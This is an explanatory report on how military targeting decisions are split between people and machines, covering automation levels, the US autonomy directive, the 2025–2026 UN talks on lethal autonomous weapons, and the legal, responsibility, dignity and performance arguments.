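# Human and machine decisions in military command: when automation is inappropriate and how to measure it

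## How military decisions are divided between people and machines

Armed forces use machines to watch for targets, sort sensor data, recommend what to attack and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. People do the rest and answer for the result. Military doctrine, law and human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people operate machines, all deal with how to divide these tasks. Many of the rules call for "appropriate" human involvement without specifying how to recognise it.

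In *What, Why and When?*, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) give practical reasons for armed forces to hand work to machines. Heavy losses favour cheap uncrewed machines, and Ukraine reportedly lost more than 10,000 drones a month in 2023. A vehicle that steers itself also keeps going when an enemy jams its radio link, and software can process more data than staff can read. They also advise caution because military AI is brittle. It fails in surprising ways, an adversary can fool it, and commanders have little incentive to field a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. When the paper was written, people were still the primary operators and AI mostly supported them.

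In a concept note that the UK government published in May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle call the growing use of human-machine teams in decisions inevitable, necessary and desirable. They place decisions on a continuum from human-only to fully autonomous, and name seven factors that move a decision along it: the situation, time, information, technology, law, risk and trust. A staff can use this list as a reminder, but it does not determine where a particular decision belongs. Two officers could work through all seven factors for the same strike and place the decision at very different points on the continuum.

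### Command and control

Command and control is the military term for how commanders make decisions and get forces to carry them out. The US definition, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), is based on the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over assigned forces. NATO's 2017 definition is similar. *Mapping of C2* (2020), a survey by NATO's command and control centre (C2COE), found that definition in a glossary but not in doctrine, and called the omission remarkable.

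Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as the direction that conveys the commander's decisions and intent. Intent is what the commander wants the operation to achieve, and subordinates follow it when the plan no longer fits. A brigade commander exercises command when she orders a battalion to stop enemy rockets from hitting a town. If she later moves a drone to the next valley, or calls off a strike because families have come back to the road, she is exercising control, and she needs reports to know what to correct.

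Software can take over much of control, such as carrying reports, comparing progress with the plan and proposing corrections. The definitions of command, however, attach it to a person. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control*, names subordinate commanders as the people who receive authority when a force distributes control. A commander can still let a machine act within limits, such as an area, a period and a class of target. Doing so hands some of the judgment to the machine, and it is hard to say how much.

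### One strike, from detection to assessment

The division between people and machines matters most in targeting. In a student guide, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the joint targeting cycle into six phases: commanders set objectives, staffs develop and prioritise targets, analysts work out which capabilities could affect them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and the staff assesses the result. Planners can take most targets through this cycle well ahead of time, which is called deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear during operations, and the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting*, has a separate chapter on it.

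Dynamic targeting has six steps in the targeting doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018): find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*.

Suppose a mobile rocket launcher leaves a wood at dusk. In the find step, a drone's camera records it and detection software marks it as a possible launcher, so machines have done the sensing and begun the analysis. In the fix step, the staff establish where the vehicle is and what it is. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places positive identification in this step of dynamic targeting, when forces confirm that the object is the target they are after. A classifier that labels the vehicle therefore contributes to one of the gravest judgements in the chain before anyone has discussed a weapon.

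Next, software tracks the launcher from one sensor to another and predicts its route. If the software switches by mistake to a lorry that drives behind the same barn, every later step concerns the wrong vehicle. In the target step, the staff pick a weapon and a moment, estimate the harm to civilians, check the list of places that forces must not strike, and seek approval. A machine can check the list, rank the available weapons and recommend one. It can also choose one option and go ahead unless somebody objects.

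Either a crew or a machine may then fire. Some missiles use their own seekers to sense and choose a target one last time after launch, when the crew may no longer be able to call them back. To assess the strike, software compares pictures from before and after it, and the staff decide whether to start again.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator intervening in those tasks. A decision-support system is software that gathers information or ranks or recommends options, while a person formally decides. Neither definition depends on how sophisticated the system is, so a missile battery that applies fixed rules about speed and direction can be an autonomous weapon, while a large neural network that processes thousands of images a day can be decision support.

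Changing a setting can move some equipment from one category to another. The American Patriot air-defence system uses the same radar, computer and crew in both its semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode the operator must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the operator intervenes.

The definition of decision support requires only that a person formally make the decision. If an officer approves every recommendation without reading it, the tool still counts as decision support, even though its output determines what gets hit. Anyone who regulates the two kinds of system differently should consider that they may behave alike in use.

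### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the division of work by where a person stands relative to a control loop. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can watch the machine and stop it, and a person out of the loop has no part in its actions once it is activated.

Definitions of "on the loop" vary. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, use it for an operator who monitors a system and can intervene in real time, which engineers also call supervisory control. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use it for a user who controls only the planning of the automation, and reserve "in the loop" for one who can start or stop it. An operator who monitors a running battery and can stop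 it is therefore on the loop by the first definition but arguably in the loop by the second. A treaty or contract that used "on the loop" without defining it would be ambiguous.

Cowen and Williams also distinguish management by consent, in which the operator must agree before the machine acts, from management by exception, in which the operator intervenes only when something looks wrong. They prefer consent wherever there is time for it, because it keeps the operator engaged and they expect it to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

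A point-defence weapon, which protects a ship or base from missiles already close by, may have to respond faster than any supervisor could. Boardman and McNeish add that jamming can cut the link to the operator, and that there can be more systems than people are able to watch. In these cases, commanders can exercise control only in advance, by limiting where, for how long and in what manner the system may act, and by setting the conditions under which it must abort. The resulting attack is labelled "out of the loop", even though the officers who set those limits may have thought harder about it than anyone at a console would have.

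The labels also fail in the other direction. Suppose two officers must each approve every strike. One has twenty minutes, the original video and a colleague who knows the village. The other has fifteen seconds and a red box on a still image. Both are "in the loop", because the label records only who may act. It would be the same if the second officer approved strikes without looking at the image. The problem dates back to at least 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described how automation was creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

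Diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have a name for the bad case, "nominal human control". As Boardman and McNeish explain it, a system includes a person mainly to satisfy policy, or to take the blame, while that person lacks the time, the understanding or the means to affect what happens. A NATO team to which Boardman belonged tried to say what the better case would need, and arrived at six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

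- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does, on the spot or beforehand
- enough time to do so
- sufficient understanding of the situation
- sufficient understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

These six conditions come much closer to describing judgement than having a human in the loop does. They help an operator judge well, but an operator who has all six could still approve a bad recommendation without scrutiny.

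### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers have had a finer scale than the loop categories for decades. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. The version below paraphrases the one that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which Gawron reproduces in *Automation in Aviation* (2019).

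| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
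| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 1 | Gives no help |

The ten levels differ in more than one way. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer and fewer options. If the operator does nothing, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts whatever the operator does, and the levels differ only in what it reports. A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and, for most purposes, out of the loop above that.

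Some evidence suggests that the level of automation affects how well people perform, as well as what they are allowed to do. Gawron describes a study by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that used a shorter, five-level scale and tested how people coped when the automation failed. People who had been working manually gave the highest share of correct responses, and those who had been working under full automation gave the lowest. After the failure, everyone had to do the job themselves, so a difference in formal authority cannot explain the gap.

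Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. This change matters more for targeting. Each function can have its own level of automation. The numbered scale above applies to the third function, and "high" and "low" are enough to describe the others.

The air-defence example is Patriot in its automatic mode. The targeting example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to run image recognition on satellite and drone pictures, show the detections on a shared map and help match targets with weapons. The placings are rough because settings and local practice vary.

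| Function | Patriot, automatic mode | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the radar searches and tracks by itself | High: software collects the feeds, though staff direct many of the sensors |
| Analysing information | High: the computer classifies each track, for instance by speed and path | High for detecting objects, lower for working out what they mean |
| Selecting an action | Level 6: the computer picks the track to engage and the operator can veto | Level 3 or 4: the software proposes and staff choose |
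| Carrying it out | High: the battery launches and guides the interceptor | Low: a crew or a separate weapon makes the attack |

If the Patriot crew switches to semi-automatic mode, one cell changes from level 6 to level 5. The operator now has to approve the launch, but bases that approval on a classification the computer made in the same way as before. No single level describes how automated the decision is in either system.

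With the targeting tool, the effect is easier to miss. Suppose the imagery contains 400 vehicles, the software displays 12 of them as likely launchers, and an officer approves strikes on 3. She made a real choice in rejecting 9 candidates, but the software had already excluded the other 388 vehicles. If one of those was a launcher, nothing would have prompted her to overrule the software. A high level of automation early in the chain can shape the outcome even when the level at the point of decision is low, so a rule about who approves the strike will not change the effect of the earlier automation.

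The scheme describes how designers have divided the work, but researchers have doubted that it predicts what operators will do. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real operating environments. A level describes the equipment and its procedures, so someone has to observe operators at work to find out whether a particular person at level 5 reads the screen before pressing the button on a given night.

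Whether a division of work between people and machines is inappropriate depends on the standard used to judge it, and a decision can meet one standard while failing another. According to a comment among the national reservations to NATO's targeting doctrine, policy alone can put a site on the no-strike list, so an attack on it may break the rules of the operation without breaking the law of war. A machine could also comply with the law and hit what its operators intended, yet still offend those who believe that only a person should decide to kill. Assessing any shared decision therefore requires specifying the legal, moral or performance standard by which the division of work is inappropriate, and what evidence an observer could find in a test, a log or the record of a strike to show it.

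## What the rules require of human judgement

The most detailed rules on human judgement in the use of weapons are in two texts. The first is the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. The second is a text that a group of government experts worked on in Geneva from 2024 to 2026, which could become the basis of a treaty. Both call for "appropriate" human judgement. An inspector with access to the weapon, its logs and its crew could quickly show a breach of some clauses, but for others it is hard to say what evidence would count.

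### The American directive

The current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 25 January 2023. Its central clause requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets that an operator has selected. It defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so any assessment it reserves to the operator must be made by a human, as Sari (2026) points out.

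The directive covers guided munitions that can select their own targets, but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. It is less clear whether it covers targeting software that is separate from any weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing and prioritising targets, but a shared map that ranks targets for a staff is arguably not a weapon system.

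Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment such as missiles. This exemption probably covers Patriot in its automatic mode when it protects a base. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

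American officials deliberately left the level of judgement open. They told the UN expert group in 2018 that no fixed level suits every context, because the right amount differs between weapons, types of operation and even functions of a single weapon. They also separated judgement over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. On this view, a commander who decides where, when and why to use a weapon has exercised judgement, even if nobody operates it manually afterwards. This is a reasonable reply to the demand that a person approve each shot from a ship's last-line defensive gun, but it leaves the central clause without a threshold.

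An inspector could show that the Pentagon had broken its own directive by finding a missing signature on a senior review, or a trial in which a weapon kept attacking outside its intended area. The directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else to stop or request the operator's input. A breach of the central clause is much harder to show, because the clause requires only a design that *allows* judgement, and a crew that approves every recommendation unread does not make the design defective. A separate clause requires people to use these weapons with "appropriate care", but "appropriate" is again undefined.

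### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The revision is unclassified, but only the 2018 edition is publicly available. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text and described it in June, in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, this is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

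Elsewhere the authors are more cautious. They warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and in an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting, they note that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tool they use. The authors also write that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that require clear ethical guidelines, but they do not provide any.

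When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the reply is difficult to test, because the official did not define "critical", and the claim about AI is true of Patriot in its automatic mode only if the battery's rule-based software does not count as AI. On the same day, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents for commanders that would keep human judgement "at the center" of every targeting decision. A log could show who approved a strike, but it is unclear what log entry would show that human judgement was no longer at the centre.

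A presidential memorandum, also from June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, but it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued a new version of the directive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up a new command that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on instructions of 30 November for the command, which is meant to start work by October 2027. The milestones she lists concern careers in robotics, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, and do not include a revised rule on human judgement.

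Suppliers can also try to set limits through their contracts. Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, clashed with the department over such limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company wants people to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use a model for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law. If a human really is in the loop for every critical decision, Anthropic's condition on weapons would barely restrict the Pentagon today. It would start to do so if the department adopted the completely autonomous systems that the new doctrine anticipates, but requiring a human decision would not ensure that the decision was made carefully.

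### The United Nations draft of December 2025

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be aimed at military targets alone. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its Chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), gives the fullest wording of the proposed limits.

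The draft covers autonomous weapons as defined above, including those whose target parameters a person set beforehand. It does not cover decision-support systems, so it would not apply to an officer who hurries through a machine's list of targets.

Several of the draft's prohibitions restate international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Forces must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military advantage they expect, and take precautions before and during an attack. A more specific clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as that law requires. To produce evidence on this, engineers can write down what they expect a weapon to do in each of fifty trials, run the trials and count the unexpected results. The draft does not specify how many unexpected results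 would be too many.

The central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states need in order to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair had asked delegates which features of the context should determine how much judgement is necessary and when, and whether people could exercise it indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The December wording settles neither question. The draft has an advantage over the American directive, though, because it lists measures through which states should secure this judgement and control.

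The most concrete of these measures limits the scale of an operation, including its target types, duration and geographical scope, and the number of engagements the weapon may undertake by itself. For example, a commander might authorise a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, to attack radars within six square kilometres for forty minutes, with at most two engagements. If the log shows a third engagement, or an attack in the fifty-first minute, anyone can see that the operation exceeded its limits.

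The draft sets no figures of its own, though. Another commander could authorise thirty days, a whole province and two hundred engagements, and the weapon could stay within every limit. The inspector could still object, because the draft says the limits should allow those responsible to anticipate and control the effects adequately. The log would show the number of engagements, but to decide whether the limits were sensible, the inspector would have to judge whether anyone could foresee what a weapon might meet in a province over thirty days.

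Another measure would stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use. Inspectors could compare the parameters before and after a mission, if the weapon records them and nobody alters the record. They would still need to decide which changes were significant.

Under the deactivation clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A test team can send the stop command and measure the delay, then repeat the trial while jamming the link. "Timely" needs a figure for each weapon, since a ten-second delay may be harmless for a slow drone but too long for an interceptor that reaches its target in eight. The clause limits the damage from a runaway weapon, but the "and/or" means it does not guarantee that a person can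 change the decision. A munition that destroys itself after half an hour could satisfy the clause even if nobody can call it back when a school bus drives into the area in the tenth minute.

States should also place these weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations. An inspector could look for a dated assessment with an officer's name on it. A missing assessment is good evidence of a breach, but a completed one is weaker evidence of compliance because the officer may have copied it from the previous mission.

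The clause on automation bias calls for states to implement measures to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible". A state that did nothing would clearly fall short, but one that gave its operators an hour-long lecture could claim to have complied, because the draft neither names a test nor sets an acceptable rate of error. Finding out whether the lecture worked would require giving operators wrong recommendations and counting how many they accepted. The clause is also rather out of place, because automation bias is an obvious danger in decision support, which the draft leaves out. It can still apply to people who supervise autonomous weapons or plan their missions.

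### What changed by September 2026

The Chair circulated a draft final report in July. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, thought the draft was a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to preserve four detailed measures on human judgement and control, along with a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

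It also regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The December draft had a looser limit, which confined use to "military objects". The difference matters because a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and return to civilian use before the weapon arrives, whereas a tank is unlikely to change its character in that time. The stricter limit would also have been fairly easy to check, because inspectors could read the list of targets loaded into the weapon.

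Delegates then had five days, from 31 August, to reach consensus. Much of the argument was about which weapons the text should cover. The draft excluded a weapon if people had chosen the specific target or group of targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records Ireland's objection that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", which it thought could let a weapon pick individuals from a broad category. The wording matters because a crew that selects "armoured vehicles in the valley" leaves much of the choice to the weapon, whereas if the crew selects four particular vehicles, an inspector can ask whether the weapon struck those four.

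According to another United Nations transcript, the Chair said on 4 September that the exclusion applies only where the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. On this interpretation, it does not apply if they give the weapon a class of objects to choose from. The Chair also stressed that coverage depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. This makes coverage easier to check, since engineers can test a capability but would have to take a manufacturer's word for its intentions.

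The prohibitions also became somewhat weaker. On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand, Chile and others regretted the deletion. Chile also complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability, according to the United Nations record of the afternoon.

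The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026). The report retains a description of autonomous weapons, the need for human judgement and control, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes heavy cuts in the last day or so. These removed the references to design and development, the reference to ethical considerations, and all four of the technical qualities that the ICRC wanted to protect. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support.

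Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to stress the losses, but a state that took part gave a similar account. When the Chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria said there that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is more favourable. He described risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The accounts also differ slightly on scope. Human Rights Watch reports that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law, while the Chair spoke of international law applicable in armed conflict, which could include more.

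The loss of predictability and reliability from the text is serious for anyone checking compliance, because engineers can test both by running a weapon many times and recording how often it behaves as expected. A requirement that people *can understand* a weapon's effects is harder to fail, since a manufacturer may claim that training would make almost any weapon understandable. Without a reference to design and development, inspectors also have less basis for objecting to a prototype, although on the last day the text still included a paragraph on legal reviews.

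It is less clear whether the December draft's other measures survived. On 3 September Peru praised the provision on automation bias, and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, so it may well have remained. On the last day Türkiye referred to a paragraph about mission parameters, which suggests that the limit on self-modification stayed in some form.

The wording on human judgement also shifted. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". But Türkiye and the Chair later spoke of "control and human judgment", which does not specify who or what exercises the control. A state could argue that a software monitor provides the control by stopping a weapon at the edge of its area, and that an officer provided the judgement by approving the mission that morning.

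Türkiye also declared that these references create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. Other states need not accept that reading, so two governments could apply the same sentence differently while each believed it was complying.

### The November Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. States gave the expert group two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol, as Anews reported. The conference chose the verb "develop" as a compromise because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

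Supporters of binding rules had wanted much more. The Associated Press reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, WFTV, 2026). Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They argued that armed forces were already deploying such weapons and that a few states had used the consensus rule to block progress for years. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

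The number of states in support depends on what they are asked to support. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 members of the CCW, a majority of its membership. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for a negotiated instrument. However, the CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Russia had set out its reasons at the September preparatory meeting. It considers existing international law fully applicable, sees no convincing case for further restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state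 to decide what form that control takes. In that case, an outside inspector can check only whether a state did what it said it would do.

The positions of Britain and China were harder to classify. Both welcomed the September report and wanted the work to continue within the CCW. Britain wanted a mandate that could attract broad support, while China wanted one that everybody could accept. After the conference, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible.

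### Which clauses an inspector could check

The table sorts the main clauses by the evidence that would reveal a breach. The UN entries follow the December 2025 draft because its measures are the most specific, though states may not keep all of them. Some clauses could go in more than one row. For example, inspectors can count engagements, but they must judge whether the permitted number was reasonable.

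| How to check | Clause | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| By counting | UN draft: limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The log shows an attack outside the limits set for the mission |
| By counting | Directive 3000.09: senior review before development and before fielding | An approval is missing, with no exemption or waiver |
| By testing | UN draft: timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | The weapon keeps operating after the stop command, and no built-in mechanism ends the mission |
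| By testing | UN draft: effects that users can anticipate and limit | Results in realistic trials differ too often from the predictions |
| By testing | Directive 3000.09: finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask the operator | The weapon continues its attack beyond them without new input |
| By testing, then judgement | UN draft: measures against automation bias | Operators accept many wrong recommendations, and the state could have done more to prevent it |
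| By judgement | UN draft: human legal assessment and due regard for ethical considerations | Reviewers find that the officer did not seriously consider the case |
| By judgement | UN draft: context-appropriate human judgement and control | Reviewers find too little human involvement for that use |
| By judgement | Directive 3000.09: appropriate levels of human judgment | Reviewers find that the design left commanders or operators too little room to judge |

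## The arguments over handing decisions to machines

Neither the American directive nor the UN draft explains why a person should take part in a decision to use force. The reason affects whether and how a person should be involved. If the aim is to spare civilians, a person should not be involved when that would lead to more civilian harm. If someone has to answer for each death, a person must be involved even when a machine would make fewer mistakes.

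### The legal argument

Critics of autonomous weapons appeal to proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. They argue that someone must weigh the harm against the military advantage, and that only a human can, because no sensor measures how much a destroyed bridge is worth to a campaign. They conclude that a machine may not decide on an attack by itself.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge while enemy tanks are driving towards it. If the tanks turn back, the bridge loses most of its military value, although it looks the same to a drone. A weapon that recognises only the bridge would attack anyway, perhaps while families were using it to flee.

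One can accept both premises and still deny that the weighing has to happen just before the strike. *Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, points out that the legal duties bind human attackers, who may be able to meet them by relying on an autonomous weapon in some circumstances but need to be much more directly involved in others. Lena Trabucco, who studies AI and international law, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, but does require that weapons and their use comply with existing obligations. A commander could therefore weigh the harm an hour before the strike, provided the answer is still right when the weapon hits.

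This leads to a dispute over what counts as one attack. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, meaning that people should have real and not just nominal control over the use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with making the case for such control over individual attacks as a legal requirement. But Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, notes that an "attack" in law can be a larger concerted effort rather than a single strike. If one attack includes a dozen strikes over two hours, a single assessment might cover them all. This argument is strong for a munition that flies for five minutes but weak for one that patrols for a day, because the assessment goes out of date, as Ireland argued in Geneva.

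### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. A machine that learns may act in ways its makers could not predict, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible for a war crime if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers built the weapon to choose for itself, so they did not choose these killings. The commanding officer ordered its use but could not control which targets it picked. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow also holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for wrongful killings, and he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

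Schieman rejects that conclusion, regards the weapon as a tool, and holds its users responsible. This argument is convincing when the users took a foolish risk. Wood compares them to someone who fires blindly into the air and is guilty of gross negligence despite not knowing where each bullet will land. The argument is less convincing when everyone tested the weapon properly and it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Then there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a well-made shell veers off course because of a hidden flaw, and few people think this makes artillery immoral. The responsibility gap is therefore a good reason to keep weapons with unpredictable failures off the battlefield, but a weaker reason to ban every autonomous weapon.

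Naming an officer to take the blame would not close the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court would struggle to convict an officer who lacked these, and a conviction would be unfair. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) models a definition of meaningful human control on the doctrine of command responsibility, which holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine applies awkwardly to machines because a machine cannot commit a crime, but it still makes sense to ask what the commander knew and could have stopped.

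### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro objected to machines killing people, even lawful targets. They argued that a human being should consider the reasons for taking a life and understand what is at stake, and that a machine can do neither. In their view, letting a machine select the victim therefore treats a person as an object. Asaro set a high standard for the human who decides, requiring enough time to deliberate, suitable training, good information and accountability (quoted in Devitt, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2023). *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), written for delegates in Geneva by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, also objects to giving machines a power over life and death that only humans had held.

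Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), bases his version of the argument on respect for enemy combatants, which he thinks autonomous weapons fail to convey. His critics replied, in a paper also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), that accepted weapons do not convey this respect either. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away does not consider the individuals in it, so anyone who accepts artillery has to explain why an autonomous weapon is worse.

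A defender of the dignity argument could answer that the gunner at least decided to fire on that trench. Wood denies that autonomous weapons decide anything, since they only carry out processes that people have set up. This does not answer Asaro and Heyns, because if the machine decided nothing and the commander chose only a class of targets, then nobody decided that this particular person should die, which is close to what they object to. Their argument is much weaker when the target is an incoming missile or an unmanned radar.

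### The performance argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A machine has no such emotions, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can hold fire until a suspicious figure proves hostile. If machines would therefore kill fewer civilians, leaving the decision to soldiers is hard to justify.

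Whether machines would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do is an empirical question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018 that robots could not adapt to the details that matter on a battlefield, such as the difference between civilians and civilians who appear to have joined an armed resistance. Machine perception has improved greatly since, so their claim needs new evidence. But even a more accurate machine could cause more deaths if it made attacks easier to carry out. Crews who wrongly strike civilians in 10 of 100 attacks do less harm than a machine that does so in 20 of 400, even though the machine's error rate is half theirs. A fair comparison would also include crews who use the machine's advice, since the choice is rarely between a machine and an unaided soldier.

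### The argument from speed

Armed forces also argue that machines must make some decisions, because attacks may arrive faster than people can decide how to respond, and a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. Devitt accepts that war is speeding up while human thought is not. She argues that training can speed up a pilot's practised reactions but not careful reasoning.

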